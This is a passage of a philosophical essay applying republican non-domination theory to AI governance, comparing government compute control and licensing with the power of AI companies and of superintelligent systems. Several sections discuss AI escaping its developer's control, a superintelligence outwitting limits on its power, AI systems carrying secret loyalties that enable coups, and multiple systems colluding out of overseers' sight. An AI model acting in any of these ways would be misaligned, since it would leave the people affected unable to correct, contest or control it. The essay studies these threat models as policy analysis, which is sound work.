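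The original example is also difficult for the constraint-holder because nobody in it loses out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's argument about separate lives supports a ban on "sacrificing one person to benefit another", but here the same people lose five masters and gain one. Nozick saw that his argument might not rule out forcing things on people for their own good. He also suggested in one chapter that people may sometimes cross the boundaries set by others' rights if they fully compensate them. Money would be poor compensation for living at an official's mercy, but release from five other masters might be enough.

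Someone who treats non-domination as a constraint can find a better reply in Ripstein's example of the nap. The stranger may have left you better off, but he still had no right to decide for you. Similarly, someone who would rather face the risk from the five companies could say that the government had no right to choose her masters for her, even less burdensome ones.

Now suppose that the office frees nine million people from all five companies but has power over only the other million, who are open-source developers the companies never controlled. A promoter will like this version even more, since it ends forty-five million relationships of domination and creates one million. But the developers lose their freedom so that other people can gain theirs, and Nozick's argument about separate lives applies directly. This version is closer to most real proposals, which put the heaviest burdens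 on the people who build AI and give the benefits to everyone else.

### What officials may leave alone

On Pettit's reading, the republican objection is therefore only partly independent of outcomes. A promoter of non-domination can treat whether the office cures cancer as irrelevant to whether people are dominated. But the promoter has to predict whether the office would restrain the companies, whether it would acquire more power, and how much private domination would continue without it. An opponent of compute control who gets these predictions wrong may oppose the measure that would have made people freest.

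Premise 3, that arbitrary power wrongs the people subject to it, also changes. A promoter can agree that living under the office is bad for people but deny that the government wronged them by creating it, if every alternative would have left them more dominated. The people under the office could still demand controls on it as soon as controls became possible.

On the constraint reading, the objection withstands evidence about both welfare and domination. But its defenders then have to explain why officials who could free people from the power of five companies may leave them under it. They can't just say that the officials would do wrong by stepping in, because the people under the companies may reasonably care more about their own position than about the officials' consciences. They also can't just say that the state is only a bystander, because on Pettit's view of Nora's marriage, people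 can complain to a state that has failed to protect them.

The best reply is that a government can do a great deal without taking arbitrary power. It can require companies to give reasons and hear appeals before cutting anyone off, and it can break up companies that have become too powerful. Ripstein's argument about roads suggests that it might also have to run data centers that anyone can use on published terms. None of these measures requires an official whom nobody can overrule. A government that refuses arbitrary power has to leave people under private domination only if every accountable measure would fail, which is probably uncommon. When that happens, it still has to justify its refusal to those people.

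*Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) defends Nozick's constraints, starting from the idea that people are allowed not to sacrifice themselves for the best overall outcome. A surgeon, for instance, needn't give away all her savings because strangers would benefit more from the money. The paper then derives a restriction on everyone else, who may not stop her from using this permission, because being allowed to refuse would be worth very little if others could force her to make the sacrifice.

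This gives the open-source developers a reason why officials may not put them under arbitrary power in order to free nine million other people. It does less for someone in the original example, who is not making a sacrifice. Pettit could also answer that the companies override people's choices, and ask why officials should care more about their own interference than about the companies'. To answer him, a defender of the constraint has to say that we are responsible for what we do to others in a way that we are not responsible for everything we fail to prevent. Many people believe this, but it is a claim about responsibility in general, and the example of the kindly master does not support it.

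### Constraints on the state alone, and finite weights

Some people might want a constraint that binds the state more tightly than anyone else, because the state claims to act in its citizens' name, they can't easily leave it, and it writes the rules everyone else must follow. On this view, officials may never create arbitrary power of their own, but they should reduce private domination as far as accountable measures allow.

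This would explain why someone might dislike the five companies and still think the uncontrolled office would be worse. But the reasons for treating the state differently are partly a matter of degree. If one company's systems ran every hospital and bank, its customers could hardly leave either, and its terms of service would affect them about as much as most laws do. The case for a special constraint on the state would then rest mainly on the state's claim to act in people's name, which a company doesn't make.

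One could also give the domination that officials impose a heavy but finite weight. Suppose it counts ten times as much as the domination they fail to prevent. Officials should then reject an office that removes five private powers but accept one that removes eleven. Someone with this view would reject the office whether it was forecast to remove three private powers or seven, but convincing evidence that it would remove thirty should change their mind.

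Someone who says that state domination counts ten times as much might hold either of two views. Suppose the Commerce Department could stop the Pentagon from creating two uncontrolled offices next year by creating one itself now. If every uncontrolled public office counts as ten, whoever creates it, the department should go ahead, because ten is less than twenty. If the extra weight applies only to what the department itself does, its own office counts as ten and the Pentagon's two count as one each, so it should refuse.

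Someone who takes the first view is still promoting a goal, but thinks public domination is worse than private domination. The second view is a weakened constraint. Pettit describes a similar contrast when he says that a consequentialist can rank two possible futures without knowing which person in them she will be. Someone who accepts constraints must first know which acts would be her own.

The weight of ten is also hard to justify. An opponent of compute control who says only that state domination counts "much more" can raise the figure whenever new evidence favours the office, and so be as hard to persuade as someone with an absolute constraint. Naming a figure in advance would prevent this, but only if people could agree on what counts as one unit of power. The example assumed that the office had as much power over each person as a company did. A real government can imprison people and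 a company can't, but a company may know far more about its users and may be able to cut off their access without passing a law.

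## Government power weighed against the power of AI companies and AI systems

Republicans call domination by a state *imperium*, or public domination, and domination by individuals, companies or other private bodies *dominium*, or private domination. Pettit thinks a state should protect people from dominium without imposing imperium on them. To do that, it needs some power, for example to stop an employer from sacking anyone who joins a union. So a republican who worries about the power that AI regulation gives officials also has to consider how much power companies, and perhaps AI systems, would have without that regulation.

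### The republican case for controlling AI companies

Jamie Susskind, a British barrister, defends regulation on republican grounds in *The Digital Republic* (2022). He argues that technology companies have dominating power because individuals have little choice but to live with the technologies these companies design and control. In a Digital Trends interview, *The world needs a better way to regulate Big Tech's unchecked power*, he compared his position with older republican causes. Republicans opposed monarchy itself, and argued for employment rights where others might have hoped for better bosses. He thinks replacing a bad chief executive with a good one would similarly miss the point. He also denies that a state stays neutral by leaving platforms unregulated, because on a platform without rules some users will hound others off it.

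In the same interview he suggested several measures, none of which requires a licence to train a model. Powerful people in the technology industry would be regulated much as doctors and lawyers are. Competition authorities would consider how much political and social power a merger creates, as well as its effect on prices. People could contest algorithms that distribute mortgages, jobs or housing. The public would also take part directly in decisions about technology, so that power didn't simply move from companies to parliament.

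Hamilton agrees with Susskind's aim but thinks his approach relies too much on democracy. Susskind wants algorithms to meet the community's moral standards, as determined democratically. Hamilton replies that those standards may violate some members' liberty. For example, if most people in a town despised a religious minority, they might vote for an algorithm that hid the minority's posts.

An obvious reply to both writers is that users can leave. Hamilton thinks leaving is too hard, because Google, for example, collects data through the email and document storage that many people need for work. Someone who deletes every account still lives under the politicians and laws that other people's feeds helped to bring about. This second point depends on whether the algorithms can change what people think. Hamilton accepts that recent research dispels some fears about radicalization, but says that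 the potential to influence society is enough to compromise freedom. That seems too quick. A company that could change people's minds but chose not to would resemble the kindly master, but a company whose algorithm can't change them much doesn't have that power.

AI's power over people is easier to show in hospitals, banks, courts and benefits offices, which Maas (2024) discusses in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties, since someone who doesn't get treatment may be too ill to work. As the services hand decisions to AI, the people who build and run the systems gain power over everyone who uses the services. Nobody can easily opt out of hospitals and courts, so Maas concludes that digital domination concerns every citizen of a modern, digital society.

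Maas thinks two popular remedies are inadequate. The first is to make AI systems explain their decisions, but a dictator could explain every decree and still do as he liked. The second is to consult the public during design, but developers currently decide whom to consult and can ignore what they hear. Maas therefore wants laws that let citizens force developers to act on their input. In the doctoral thesis *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), Maas adds that the law should require each design team to include an independent person trained in consultation. Maas also supports the European Union's AI Act there, but criticises its wording that developers should involve outsiders "when relevant" because this leaves the choice to developers.

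One of the thesis's examples concerns the state more than any company. In allocating childcare benefits, the Dutch authorities used a system that was likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. A limit on computing power would not have helped those parents, because such a system needs very little of it. They needed notice of the decision, reasons for it and a way to appeal, which would also help people against a bank or a private hospital.

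These arguments make a good case for regulating how companies and governments use AI on people. They give much less support to licensing the training of large models or controlling chips, unless building a model can itself put people under someone's power.

### Risks that nobody agreed to bear

Building a model may dominate people by exposing them to danger. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) begins with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a test. In another case, contractors had janitors clean Amazon offices that people infected with the coronavirus had used. Nobody told the janitors about the infections, although the company took care to inform its technology and finance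 staff.

The boy wasn't harmed, but most people would say that the company wronged him. For Aaron James, the explanation is that people have an interest in controlling their own exposure to danger. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves her fewer safe routes even if she never steps in one. Maheshwari and Nyholm think such accounts don't fully explain what is wrong with the relationship between those who impose a risk and those exposed to it. On their view, people who can impose serious risks unchecked decide what others may safely do, as Pettit's doorkeeper does. They call this a *dominating risk imposition* when the people exposed can't avoid, resist or contest the risk.

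AI laboratories seem to fit this description fairly well. A laboratory that trains a model capable of helping terrorists or escaping its developer's control puts at risk people who will never use the model and can't avoid the danger. They seldom hear of the danger beforehand. Hugging Face's staff, for instance, had no say in the OpenAI test that ended in a break-in to their systems. Whether people can contest the risk depends on the law. If they can only sue after an accident, the laboratory has in effect decided for everyone how much danger is acceptable.

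Whether imposing a risk counts as interference is less clear. Hamilton quotes Pettit's early definition of interference as "a more or less intentional attempt" to worsen someone's choices. A passenger who unknowingly takes another's favourite seat on the train doesn't interfere with her. No laboratory is trying to help terrorists, and Google wasn't trying to hit the boy. But a laboratory that has tested a model and knows the danger is more like a drunk driver, who also doesn't mean to hit anyone, than like the passenger. If its managers knowingly go ahead, it seems fair to hold them responsible for making other people's choices less safe.

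Imposing a risk on others does not always amount to dominating them. Drivers impose risks, for example, but they must obey speed limits that voters can change. Suppose two laboratories each train a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident. The first chose that level of risk itself. The second had to stay within a limit set by the legislature, and outside inspectors checked its estimate. Both pose the same danger to the public, but only the first decides at will how large that danger is.

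Republicans can therefore use the argument about risk to support licensing, but not every kind of licensing. If a licensing director can approve a dangerous model as a favour to its developer, he has arbitrary power over everyone the model puts at risk. A secret government project would have the same power, and the people at risk might be even less able to discover it.

### A master that means well

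People can sometimes dismiss those who run companies and governments, but they might not be able to dismiss an AI system far more capable than any human. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers got control we would "survive at their sufferance", and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Many researchers who take this danger seriously have looked for ways to make such a system friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeeded, people would be unfree, as a slave with a kindly master is.

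Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, considers whether a friendly AI could have power over people without dominating them. It might interfere only when that was good for us, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might instead act like a civil service, asking people what they wanted and carrying out their instructions, and Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool of this kind. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can stop its use when they aren't convinced by the reasons given, and that their last resort against a government is to overthrow it. If a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power, as is usually feared, it would follow our instructions only for as long as it wanted to.

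The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is guaranteed never to turn hostile, because it starts out wanting to serve people and never wants to change. He admits this case strains republican intuitions. Even so, he thinks the AI would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable ever to want to. Sparrow doubts engineers could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he isn't sure a machine with them would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also be risky, since its idea of our interests might differ from ours.

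Carter and Kramer could say that people are free if an AI is guaranteed never to harm them, since there is then no chance of interference. Even on republican assumptions, it is hard to say how an AI that will never want to harm people differs from one that can't want to, because the two would behave identically if the guarantee holds whatever happens. Pettit makes an exception for inner restraints as disabling as a deep neurosis, which might cover a restraint that engineers had built into a machine.

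It may be more useful to ask who can change the AI's design. If one company's staff can rewrite the AI's motives, they dominate everyone else through it. If nobody can, no human is in charge, but people can't correct the AI when it misunderstands what they want. Sparrow's worry about fixed motives is strongest in the second case, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI could want anything else.

Tony Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, asks whether legal limits would help. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over one task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve it, its authority lapses unless they renew it, and it is at least trying to do its job. Rost compares it with existing bodies that have more expertise than the people overseeing them. The European Commission knows more about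 its rules than most of its critics do, but member states, courts and the European Parliament understand enough to challenge it. Legislators can likewise change a central bank's mandate if they dislike the results.

Rost argues that if the gap in ability between a governing AI and the people overseeing it were large enough, the checks on its power would all fail together. A court couldn't tell whether the AI had exceeded its authority, and legislators couldn't judge its explanations. Republicans usually try to fix domination by changing the institution or replacing its officials, but this wouldn't help if the power came from the gap itself. Rost concludes that government by such an AI fails the test of non-domination, and that republicans would need new theory to explain what it could mean to contest a far more capable governor.

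This argument is conceptual and partly depends on treating ability as power. A chess program can beat every human player without dominating anyone, because it controls only the chess pieces. An AI that only gave advice might have little power at first, and a legislature could limit it to that role. Rost doubts that this limit would last. If the AI did its first task better than any human agency, legislators would have good reason to give it another, and each step could be democratic.

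Sparrow thinks concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, and he ends his paper by questioning whether it is wise to research AI at all. But he thinks there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He also says he struggles to judge how likely superintelligence is. His argument applies only if such a system is possible and would have the power its critics fear.

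If Sparrow is right, republicans have a reason to want somebody to control computing power, because halting the research everywhere requires an authority that can find large training runs and stop them. That authority might be hard to control, but people know how to take officials to court or vote them out, and on his assumptions they could do neither to a superintelligence. The same reasoning counts against a single government project to build a superintelligence, because even if voters controlled the project, they would lose control of what it built.

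### One controller or many holders

Most decisions about AI don't involve superintelligence, and in those cases a republican has to compare the power of governments with that of companies and private owners. The comparison depends partly on *scope*, the range of choices that someone's power reaches, and *intensity*, how badly they could worsen those choices. It also depends on how many people are subject to the power, whether they can leave, whether anyone can reverse the arrangement, and how likely someone is to check the power.

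| | One government controller | A few large companies | Many independent holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Possibly every use of advanced AI, added to the state's other powers | Whatever customers do with the company's products | Narrow for most holders, but wide for anyone who can threaten mass harm |
| Intensity | Fines, prison or a complete loss of access | Loss of an account, or subtle influence over what users see | Slight in most cases, but death for the victims of an attack |
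| Ease of exit | Emigration, which doesn't help if every country joins | Switching to another company, if one is good enough | Easy for those who deal with a holder, but impossible for victims of an attack |
| Number of people subject | Everyone in the country, and many people abroad | Each company's users, and people whom its decisions affect | Few for each holder, but possibly everyone for a dangerous one |
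| Reversibility | Voters can repeal the law, though emergency powers tend to last | Governments can break up or regulate the companies | Nobody can recall a model that strangers have copied |
| Chance of being checked | High with courts, elections and open records, but low in secret | Moderate, through competitors, courts and regulators | Good if the police can identify the holder, otherwise poor |

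How well a government controller is checked depends largely on its design. Under the accountable licensing law sketched earlier, the government would face stronger checks than most companies, whose customers can't vote on the terms of service, but a secret government project would face weaker ones.

Independent holders of AI models fall into two groups, those with safe models and those with models that can help make a weapon. Someone who runs a translation model on her laptop dominates nobody, and models like hers reduce other people's dependence on companies. If an accountant's provider closes her account, she can switch to a free model and keep working. A republican should therefore want safe models to spread widely. But spreading a model that can help make a weapon gives a few unknown people power over everyone else's lives, and nobody can escape that power by switching models.

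Central control of AI might become hard to undo. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictators, who could hold emergency power for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, the most admired of them, resigned after sixteen days, but Rost adds that in the twentieth century emergency powers tended to outlast their emergencies. Expertise might also be lost. After ten years with only one permitted laboratory, there might be nobody outside it who knows how to build a competitor.

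The entries in the table can't be added up because there is no agreed unit of power. The comparison matters most to those who treat non-domination as a goal to promote. Based on it, they can more easily justify leaving ordinary models to many holders and giving an accountable public body some control over dangerous ones than a single policy for both.

### Whether rivals restrain one another

Some opponents of central control think that many holders of advanced AI would keep one another in check, much as competing companies or rival states do. Whether this works depends on what a dangerous holder wants. If a hundred others have comparable systems, they help restrain someone who wants to rule, because that person has to overcome or deter them all. They offer less protection against someone who only wants to kill, who doesn't have to defeat them and can act before they know about it.

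Suppose that each of a hundred holders of a dangerous model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance each year of using it for a massacre. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent a year, and with a thousand holders it is about 63 percent. The other holders could help catch the culprit and prepare by repairing software or developing vaccines, so the danger would depend on how well such defences worked. But the spread of dangerous models would not itself restrain someone who didn't mind being caught.

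Many institutions can also fail at the same time. In Rost's account of the financial crisis of 2007–2008, each country supervised its own banks and nobody watched the system as a whole. The banks were rivals, but they didn't stop one another from taking too much risk.

If only four or five companies hold power over AI, they might cooperate too easily. The heads of the leading AI laboratories know one another well enough to meet and could agree to refuse the same customers, so they may already be what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. Competition would protect those customers only if at least one laboratory would rather have their business than keep the agreement.

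Rival holders of power are most likely to restrain one another when each has a specific right to do so. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat the most capable AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside the people, the state and companies. They argue that these systems already shape what people know, earn and are able to do, without claiming that the systems are persons. Drawing on the separation of powers and federalism, they propose checks and balances among all four. Besides dividing power, checks and balances give each holder rights over the others. A legislature can refuse a president money and a court can strike down an order, whereas companies that merely compete have no such rights over each other.

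Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals might also check one another, so that people would at least not depend on a single one. But people would then be safe only as long as the systems kept disagreeing, much as Simpson's slave with three masters is safe only as long as the masters disagree. If people couldn't tell whether the systems were colluding, they would have little control over any of them.

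### Central control and the seizure of power

Opponents of central control also fear that it would make a coup easier. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many people to help, or at least not to resist. Soldiers could refuse to fire, and civil servants could refuse orders. If AI systems could do the work of both, a small group might not need their cooperation.

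Suppose a coup needs a hundred officers, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 percent. If AI takes over the work of ninety, only ten can refuse, and the chance that all ten obey is about 60 percent. Real officers influence one another, and one refusal may not stop a coup, so the exact figures mean little. But the example shows that replacing officers with AI could greatly weaken a country's protection against coups, even if its constitution stays the same.

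Davidson and his colleagues identify three main dangers. Leaders might build a workforce of AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might give AI systems secret loyalties, which would be hard to detect even after the systems had spread through the government and the army. A few people might have exclusive access to AI exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A single project would make exclusive access much more likely, because its leaders would control the best systems and nobody else would have anything comparable. Compute control could have a similar result if officials used it to deny computing power to every laboratory but one. An ordinary licensing law would pose less of this risk, since it leaves the models with several companies, and it could help if inspectors had to look for secret loyalties before approving a model. The claim that central control makes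 a coup easier is therefore convincing for a single project but much weaker for licensing.

Leaving AI to companies doesn't remove the danger of domination. The head of a leading company might install secret loyalties in AI systems, perhaps ones that a government later buys for its army. Davidson and his colleagues want several parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities, and independent auditors to test for hidden loyalties. These auditors need some legal authority to inspect an unwilling company. A government with no power over AI companies might therefore be easier to overthrow than one with limited powers and several suppliers.

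All this is a forecast, and nobody has yet used AI in this way. On Pettit's account, a president with a loyal AI army would dominate everyone as soon as he knew he had it, even if he respected the constitution and never attempted a coup, because people could no longer resist him if he changed his mind. That would also weaken Pettit's defence of the democratic state, which relies on a public able to resist its government.

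### When governments and companies act together

The comparison so far has assumed that governments and companies are separate and can check each other. Hamilton describes cases in which they were not. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk agreed to demands from the country's leaders to censor some content on X, his social media platform. In Myanmar, the ruling military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company had to decide whether to allow it. These companies' decisions affected what people in Turkey could read and whether the Rohingya were safe, but the people affected could not overrule them.

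Companies can also use the power of governments. Maas reports that OpenAI persuaded European lawmakers to take ChatGPT out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carries stricter duties. Private bodies that often use staff from the industry will write the technical standards for the systems still in that category. If the same companies help decide what the regulator may check, a republican can't count both the regulator and the companies' rivals as full protection against them.

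Cooperation like this can remove safeguards that would work against either party alone, leaving the two with unchecked power over someone. Suppose an official phones an AI company and suggests that it close a troublesome journalist's account. The company has a large government contract and agrees. If the official had ordered the closure, the journalist could have sued for violation of her freedom of speech. But because this was only a suggestion, the official can say the company made its own decision, and the company can point to terms of service that let it close any account.

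Something similar happened in June 2026, though without any sign of collusion, when Anthropic responded to the Commerce Department's order about foreign nationals by cutting off everyone. If an American customer had complained, the company could have told her that it was obeying an order, and officials could have told her that the order didn't cover her.

A single AI project run jointly by the government and a company would make cooperation between them permanent. The project would have both the company's knowledge of its users and the state's power to imprison them. It could withhold information about its decisions from courts and journalists by claiming state secrecy or trade secrecy.

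A republican could deal with the less extreme cases by treating an official's request to an AI company as an order. Officials would have to put these requests in writing and publish them within a fixed time. Companies would have to tell users when a request had influenced a decision about them, and a user who lost access because of a request could challenge it as though the government had closed her account itself.

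## Whether the risk of catastrophe overrides the objection

Publishing officials' requests and letting users challenge them takes time that a government may not always have. Suppose a stolen AI model is helping a terrorist group make a contagious virus, and the only office that could cut the group off from computing power answers to nobody. Even people who think the state may never impose arbitrary power would probably let the office act. They would then have to say how bad a danger must be, and how sure anyone must be that it is real, before arbitrary power is allowed.

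### Constraints that give way

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether side-constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but says he hopes largely to avoid the question.

*Threshold deontology* is the best-known answer. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that such an act can become permissible once enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in a 1989 article about torture. According to Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that it becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people. Moore compares the constraint to a dam, an image he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz.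 Water can rise a long way behind a dam without affecting anything downstream, until it reaches the top.

The alternative is to hold that the constraint never gives way, as Kant did when he wrote that it was better for a whole people to perish than for injustice to be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists six ways for deontologists to deal with catastrophes and finds only these two very plausible. If someone were an absolutist about arbitrary power, no evidence of danger could override their objection to centralized AI control, but they would also have to let the terrorists finish their virus.

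People who treat non-domination as a goal to promote don't need a threshold, because they already weigh one loss against another.

### Why a thousand lives and not nine hundred

Alexander thinks any threshold is arbitrary. If it takes a thousand lives to justify torturing an innocent person, why not nine hundred, or two thousand? He suspects that deontologists add thresholds only to avoid embarrassing examples, and that nothing else in their theory supports having a threshold.

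He also points out that thresholds have strange effects when the number of lives at stake falls just short. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least a thousand lives, and 999 people are in danger. It might then be permissible to put one more person in danger, since killing the innocent person would save all thousand. Officials could do something similar by changing their estimates. If a government may create an uncontrolled office once a million lives are at stake, and its analysts have counted 950,000, officials have a reason to extend the forecast by a year or include a neighbouring country.

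The usual reply to the first charge is that a boundary can be real without being exact. Nobody can name the day a child becomes mature enough to vote, but ten-year-olds clearly aren't and thirty-year-olds clearly are, so the law picks an age in between. This explains why the number is imprecise, but not why there should be a threshold.

Moore argues in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that whether a constraint can give way depends on why it prevails in everyday cases. If the duty not to torture prevails because it is more stringent than the duty to save two or three people, it can lose when enough lives are at stake to make the duty to save them more stringent. The threshold is the point at which the two duties are equally stringent. This makes thresholds less mysterious, but it also makes a constraint look like a very weighty consideration to be balanced against others. Alexander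 and Moore admit in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that threshold deontology is in danger of collapsing into a kind of consequentialism.

On one version of the view, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Philosophers usually discuss thresholds for killing and torture. An office that can refuse AI licences at will does people a much smaller wrong, so its threshold would be lower. If saving a thousand lives could justify torturing someone, saving far fewer might justify two weeks of shutdown orders that no court could review. A single project that gave its director unchecked power over a whole population indefinitely would need a much stronger justification.

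Alexander also objects that, once the threshold is reached, the theory treats the people it sacrifices as expendable resources. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies that the constraint still applies above the threshold, even when it is right to infringe it. She compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, who is rich, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik has to kill an innocent bystander because someone has put a bomb's detonator inside the bystander's body. We would admire Claudia for acting with excitement and pride, but we would be disturbed if Janik did. Johnson thinks he ought to feel what Stephen de Wijze calls *tragic remorse*, which combines guilt and anguish with the knowledge that the act was necessary, and that reparations are often appropriate too.

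Officials who take unchecked power to stop a catastrophe owe the public an account of what they did, compensation for people who lost their work, and the return of the power as soon as the danger has passed. It would be wrong for them to enjoy the power or look for reasons to keep it.

### When nobody is sure that an act is wrong

All these examples assume that people know the facts. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) asked what an absolute constraint implies when people are uncertain. In their main example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. No one can tell whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, shooting him may be justified. If he has no idea of the danger, he is innocent, and an absolutist thinks that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person.

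If any chance of his innocence rules out the shot, the constraint forbids far too much. By the same reasoning, an absolutist who thinks it is always wrong to punish the innocent would have to close every prison, since any prisoner might be innocent. Suppose instead that shooting is permissible when the chance of innocence is below 5 percent. If two skiers on different slopes each have an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent, each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is almost 8 percent, so it seems impermissible to shoot both.

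A legislature faces the same difficulty with arbitrary power, because it can't be certain that courts will control a new agency. If republicans rejected any agency that might escape control, they would have to oppose every agency. If they instead accepted any agency with less than a 5 percent chance of escaping, a legislature could create ten agencies with a 4 percent chance each, and the chance that at least one escapes would be about a third.

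In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney accepts that such limits look arbitrary but argues that there is a principled place to draw them, which in the simplest case is one half. Above that point, holding back is more likely to be right, and it is the smaller mistake if wrong. He answers the puzzle about combinations by saying that deontologists judge acts one at a time. That answer is easier to accept for the skiers than for the agencies, because the same public lives under all ten agencies.

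### A million certain deaths or a small chance of eight billion

Jackson and Smith's puzzle is about uncertainty over whether an act breaks a constraint. Governments also have to decide what to do when they know a measure would impose arbitrary power but aren't sure that the catastrophe would happen without it.

Suppose the constraint against creating an uncontrolled AI office gives way if the office would certainly save a million lives, but not fewer. Now suppose the office would instead remove a 1 percent chance of human extinction, which would kill about eight billion people. One way to compare the cases is to multiply the deaths by their probability. One percent of eight billion is 80 million, so the constraint gives way. If the chance is only 0.01 percent, the result is 800,000, and the constraint holds. The threshold is 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000.

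Other ways of treating the probability lead to different answers.

| Rule | 1 percent chance of extinction | 0.01 percent chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the deaths by their probability | Gives way | Holds, narrowly |
| Multiply, and also count a trillion people who would otherwise live in the future | Gives way | Gives way |
| Multiply, but ignore any chance below 1 in 1,000 | Gives way | Holds |
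| Act only if the catastrophe is more likely than not | Holds | Holds |
| Compare what each person stands to lose | Probably gives way | Probably holds |

The standard advice in decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* warns that this may give implausible weight to small chances of outcomes such as extinction. If a trillion future lives count, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them equals an expected loss of a million lives. A constraint that yields to a risk that small would rarely restrain a government, because almost any official could claim a risk of that size.

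Ignoring very small chances has its own problem, because the size of a chance depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Someone could split a 1 percent risk into two hundred scenarios of 0.005 percent each, by type of model, country and year, and then dismiss every one. Barrington (2022) discusses this difficulty as partition sensitivity in *Deontological decision theory*. Waiting to act until a catastrophe is more likely than not seems reckless, because nobody would run a nuclear reactor with a 40 percent chance of melting down.

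The last rule comes from philosophers who doubt that harms to different people add up. John Taurek argued that two deaths are not twice as bad as one for anybody, since each person suffers only their own. Under this rule, a government should compare what each person would lose with the office and without it. A 0.01 percent chance of dying is roughly an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year, and few Americans would accept an official with unchecked power over them to eliminate that risk. A 1 percent chance is a hundred times greater, and many people would accept a lot to avoid it. But this comparison leaves out a special feature of extinction, which is that nobody would be left.

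Whichever rule one prefers, the relevant risk is the part that only an *uncontrolled* office could remove. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 3 percent, that an accountable licensing law would cut it to 2 percent, and that an office free of courts and voters would cut it to 1.9 percent because it could act faster and keep more secrets. Removing the checks then lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. On the first rule, that is still enough to justify removing them, because it prevents eight million expected deaths. But if outside scrutiny would catch the office's mistakes and make the accountable law just as effective, the risk of extinction gives no reason to go without checks.

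### How much the forecasts differ

The best-known estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups argued over the question for months without getting much closer to agreement.

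*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. These figures therefore cover more than extinction. Individual experts differ still more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has put the risk below 0.01 percent.

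In an expected-value calculation, an uncontrolled office must lower the risk by 0.0125 percentage points to save a million lives. On this reasoning, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should accept the office if it removes one four-hundredth of that risk. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure should require it to remove about a thirtieth. LeCun should reject the office even if it would remove all the risk, if he counts only people alive today.

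So threshold deontologists can't treat the republican objection as fully independent of evidence. They can ignore small benefits, but they need forecasts to know whether the benefits are small. Those forecasts are poor, because the tournament and the survey took place before the systems of 2026 existed and concern only total risk. The effect of any particular law is much harder to predict, and the effect of leaving out its checks is harder still.

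### The empty world

Extinction causes a different problem for people who treat non-domination as a goal. If the goal is to minimise domination, an empty world achieves it perfectly, because no one is left to dominate or be dominated. R. N. Smart raised a similar problem in 1958 for people who want only to minimise suffering, pointing out that on their view a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to do so.

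Maximizing the *share* of people who are undominated doesn't help. In a country of 1,000 people, 100 of them slaves, a plague that killed only the slaves would raise the share from 90 to 100 percent. Maximizing the number of undominated people is better, since an empty world would score zero. But the plague would leave that number at 900, so the slaves' deaths wouldn't count as a loss.

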